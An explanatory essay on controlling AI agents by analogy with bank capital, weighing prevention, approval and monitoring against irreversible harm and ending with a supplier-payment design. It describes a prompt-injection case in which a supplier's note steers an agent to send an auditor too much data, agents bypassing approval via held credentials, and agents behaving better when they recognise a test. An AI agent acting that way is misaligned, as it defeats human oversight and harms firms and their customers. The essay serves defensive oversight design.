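Capital protects a bank partly because all of the bank's losses can be measured in money. Agents can cause harms that have no common unit, such as a lost payment and an exposed medical record. The safeguards against these harms are not interchangeable either. A bank can use a dollar of capital to cover a dollar of loss on any trading desk, but a firm that uses agents cannot use spare reviewing time in place of a backup.

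The largest obstacle is that some harm is permanent. Nagaraj and Lee write the share of harm that a firm can recover as

ψ = P(detected in time) × P(repaired, given detection)

If a firm detects 90% of wrong file edits in time and can repair 95% of those, it undoes 85.5% of the harm. A leaked file cannot be repaired in this way, so even perfect detection would undo none of the harm.

A firm can still set money aside for fines and compensation, or buy insurance. This may keep the firm solvent and give its customers some compensation, but it can't make their exposed data private again. Bank capital protects depositors better because a bank owes them money, and with enough capital it can repay them in full.

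### The case that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a theorem. A firm wants to keep the expected shortfall of its financial harm per session below a limit, and it has three kinds of control. Review detects and stops harmful acts, rollback reverses them, and prevention makes them impossible, for instance by taking away a permission. Some acts are irreversible. They happen in a share p of sessions, and each costs at least θ. The theorem assumes that neither review nor rollback has any effect on these acts. Then, however much the firm spends on both, expected shortfall at confidence level α cannot fall below

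θ × min{1, p/(1 − α)}

In the illustration, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and α is 99%. Sessions with irreversible acts therefore make up 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss across that worst 1% is at least about $30,000. The simulated average is about $148,000 because many of the acts cost far more than $50,000. The firm's limit for this average is $2,500. The cheapest design that met all the firm's limits made about 99% of the irreversible acts impossible.

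A VaR limit could have hidden the problem. In a related simulation, enough review and rollback brought the 99% VaR below $2,500, but expected shortfall never fell below that amount.

The weak point is the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible act. Review after the fact cannot, but approval before execution can, because a payment waiting for a manager's signature has not happened yet. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and note that if review stops irreversible acts with probability q, the lower bound shrinks to 1 − q times its original size. They describe the strict result as a claim about how a particular system arranges its controls, which a firm has to defend case by case.

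Approval would still have to stop at least 98.3% of the irreversible acts to bring $148,000 down to $2,500. In the related simulation, where review could stop such acts, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, but they could not examine everything when many arrived at once. About 660 irreversible events remained per million sessions. A second check would have to stop 99.85% of those to leave only one per million sessions.

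### When monitoring comes too late

A second result concerns monitoring while agents run. Suppose irreversible acts occur at random at an average rate of Λ per day. The chance of at least one in T days is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At an average rate of one act per 1,000 days, the chance of at least one act in a year is 31%. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this chance stays the same regardless of how many monitors the firm runs, how often they check, or what they do after an alert. Removing the permissions that account for nine-tenths of the acts would lower it to 3.6%.

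The proof assumes that irreversible acts take no time and that their rate depends only on what the agent is able to do. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. The simulation cannot independently support the conclusion, because Nagaraj and Lee programmed the acts to occur regardless of the monitoring.

There is often some warning, because an agent that has read a malicious web page may take several more steps before it does anything irreversible. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor detected violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance. Suppose a hijacked agent will make one irreversible payment, equally likely at any of its next 12 steps. A monitor that halts the agent after four steps has a two-thirds chance of preventing the payment.

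Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the act, and that a monitor that detects the act as it happens will always be too late. This is right for acts that come without warning. They accept that a confirmation step or a settlement delay gives the firm a chance to intervene, but they classify both as prevention, so the claim that only prevention works is partly a matter of definition. The two results count most against a firm that relies on detecting irreversible acts after they happen.

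For reversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee consider monitoring decisive, provided it is fast enough. They estimate the average time to detect a drift as

delay = Δ × (½ + ln(1/a)/D)

where Δ is the time between looks, a is the tolerance for false alarms, and D measures how much evidence each look provides. In their example, a trading agent's position is drifting towards a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. With a at 0.001 and D at 0.2, detection takes about 35 looks. A monitor that looks every tenth of a second needs 3.5 seconds, while one that looks every 30 seconds needs more than 17 minutes.

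### Matching the control to the action

A firm cannot have a person review every action before an agent takes it, so it has to choose where fast detection matters. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil-society groups, proposes a way to choose in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025). The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls a person.

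The report proposes more of this monitoring where the stakes are higher, where actions are harder to reverse, and where the agent has more freedom, such as a lasting memory or its own choice of tools. An agent that schedules meetings needs less monitoring than one that handles medical data. Because no single control catches everything, the report recommends layering controls before an action, during it and across a series of steps. It also warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agents, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm the people who use it.

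The report's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data, and sent messages. These categories are rather broad, since a firm with a good backup can restore a deleted file. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A backup meets the first condition, but it cannot meet the third once an outsider has seen the change.

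Even a successful restoration can do damage. In the experiments, putting back the saved copy of a file also erased edits that someone else had made since.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by reversibility and put 21% in the least reversible one. The ratings are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

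Sources disagree about whether sending an e-mail is irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies it as a recoverable action, which an agent may take as long as it notifies the user. Partnership on AI counts sent messages as irreversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that agents save enough information to roll back their actions, but acknowledges that this may not work for sent e-mails. Treating e-mail as irreversible is safer for anything confidential, because nobody can make a recipient forget what they have read.

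### What approval needs in order to work

Approval before execution protects a firm only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must get approval before merging code into a project. If the agent holds the credential for merging, it can call the merge function directly and skip the approval.

The software must also carry out the reviewer's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 7 of 300 approved actions were never finished. More seriously, four publicly available workflows for the automation tool n8n carried out the protected action after the reviewer had rejected it. An agent may also act on an approval that somebody revoked after the agent saw it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) therefore proposes checking the approval again when the effect becomes permanent.

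Reviewers can also approve a harmful action because they see too little of what led to it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note influence the agent, which asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. Sending the auditor a file is normally fine, so a reviewer who saw only this request could approve it without realising that the file contained more than totals. The paper recommends showing reviewers the consequences of an action, based on a record that does not rely on the agent's account.

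Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that applies once an agent has read data. It requires approval for any action that could send data out, including fetching a web page, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a specific action, and the rule would have required approval for that action in all 29. A simpler rule that required approval only before the agent changed something would have done so in 18.

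The better rule triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule. But that is still about 1.6 requests per run, so a firm with 10,000 runs a day would receive about 15,700 requests. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would occupy 16 people full-time. The recordings also cannot show whether a reviewer would have refused the harmful actions.

### Where agents are easier to control than banks

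A firm can read an AI agent's log to look for the step that went wrong, whereas a bank investigating a market crash has prices but no record of why millions of investors sold. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a tool that automates this search and located failures 23.6 percentage points more accurately than prompting a language model to do it. This advantage depends on good records, and Partnership on AI's *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* reports that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the ones firms need. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that agents are becoming harder to monitor.

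A firm can also copy an agent and run it through the same simulated disaster a thousand times, changing one detail each time, whereas a bank cannot rerun the 2008 crisis with a different risk limit. But an agent may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

A firm can revoke an AI agent's permissions more easily than a bank can exit a position. The bank needs a buyer, and in a crisis there may be none. The firm can cut off access within seconds without anyone else's consent, although it loses whatever work the agent was doing with that access.

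Speed and scale offset some of these advantages. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. It also mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Being able to revoke an agent's access in seconds is of little use until somebody notices the problem, and an agent that takes one action per second takes 7,200 in two hours.

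Srikumar (who also worked on the Partnership on AI report) and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes agents. Anthropic did something similar with a filter that checks its models' outputs. It ran a check that uses little compute on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first check flagged, which cut the extra compute from 23% to about 1%.

Some object to restricting agents instead of monitoring them, because restrictions alone assume that a firm can predict how its agents will fail. The objection is fair, but removing a permission takes less foresight than it implies. A firm that denies an agent access to its payment system does not need to know whether a software fault, a careless instruction or an attacker would have caused a wrong payment. It does need to know which permissions can cause serious harm. It cannot remove the ones the agent needs for its job,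 so monitoring and approval matter most for those.

On balance, the advantages are greatest before an agent acts, when a firm can rehearse disasters and decide what to allow. After an irreversible act, a readable log can help prevent another.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 2,000 supplier invoices a day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends approval for every payment, which would take 100 hours of work a day at three minutes each. Nagaraj and Lee list three options for a customer-service agent that can issue payments: requiring human approval, letting the agent only draft payments, or removing the permission. The company can do better by choosing a control for each action separately.

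| Action | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to orders | Yes | Aggregate monitoring |
| Pay a supplier's usual account, up to $5,000 a day | Yes, during a four-hour hold | Aggregate monitoring during the hold |
| Make any other payment | Rarely | Approval before execution |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not for payments already sent | Remove the permission |
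| E-mail payment records to outsiders | No | Remove the permission |

Matching errors are common and easy to correct, so the company can track the share of invoices that fail to match and investigate when it changes.

Most payments are small. Suppose 1,900 a day fall under the $5,000 limit and average $900, for a total of about $1.7 million. If a fault makes the agent pay every invoice twice, the total doubles, and the company can cancel the extra payments before the hold ends. A single wrong payment would not noticeably change the total. If one in 20,000 is wrong and the company never recovers the money, it loses about 24 payments a year, or $21,000. Nagaraj and Lee give irrevocable payments as an example of harm that no reserve can undo. But the company loses only money on these small payments, so it can set aside $21,000 a year to cover them, much as a bank sets aside capital.

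The limit applies to each supplier's daily total because a fraudster could otherwise split $50,000 into eleven payments of about $4,500 and avoid review.

The other 100 payments a day need approval, which takes one person about five hours. Suppose one in 1,000 is fraudulent and the average fraud is $40,000. That is 25 frauds a year, totaling $1 million. If the approver stops 90% of them, the company loses $100,000 a year. Monitoring after the fact might reveal a pattern and prevent later frauds, but it would not recover money already sent. The agent must not hold the credential that releases these payments, and the approver should see whether the account is new and how much the supplier has already received that day.

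Changes to suppliers' bank details are rare, perhaps five a week, but a false one would redirect every later payment meant for that supplier. Small payments would look routine because the false account would be listed in the system as the supplier's usual one. Removing the agent's permission to make these changes would add less than an hour of work a week, since an employee can phone the supplier and make each change in ten minutes.

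The agent does not need to write its own e-mails to outsiders about payments, because ordinary software can send each supplier a fixed message with the invoice number and the amount. The company also has to block other ways of sending data out, such as unrestricted web access.
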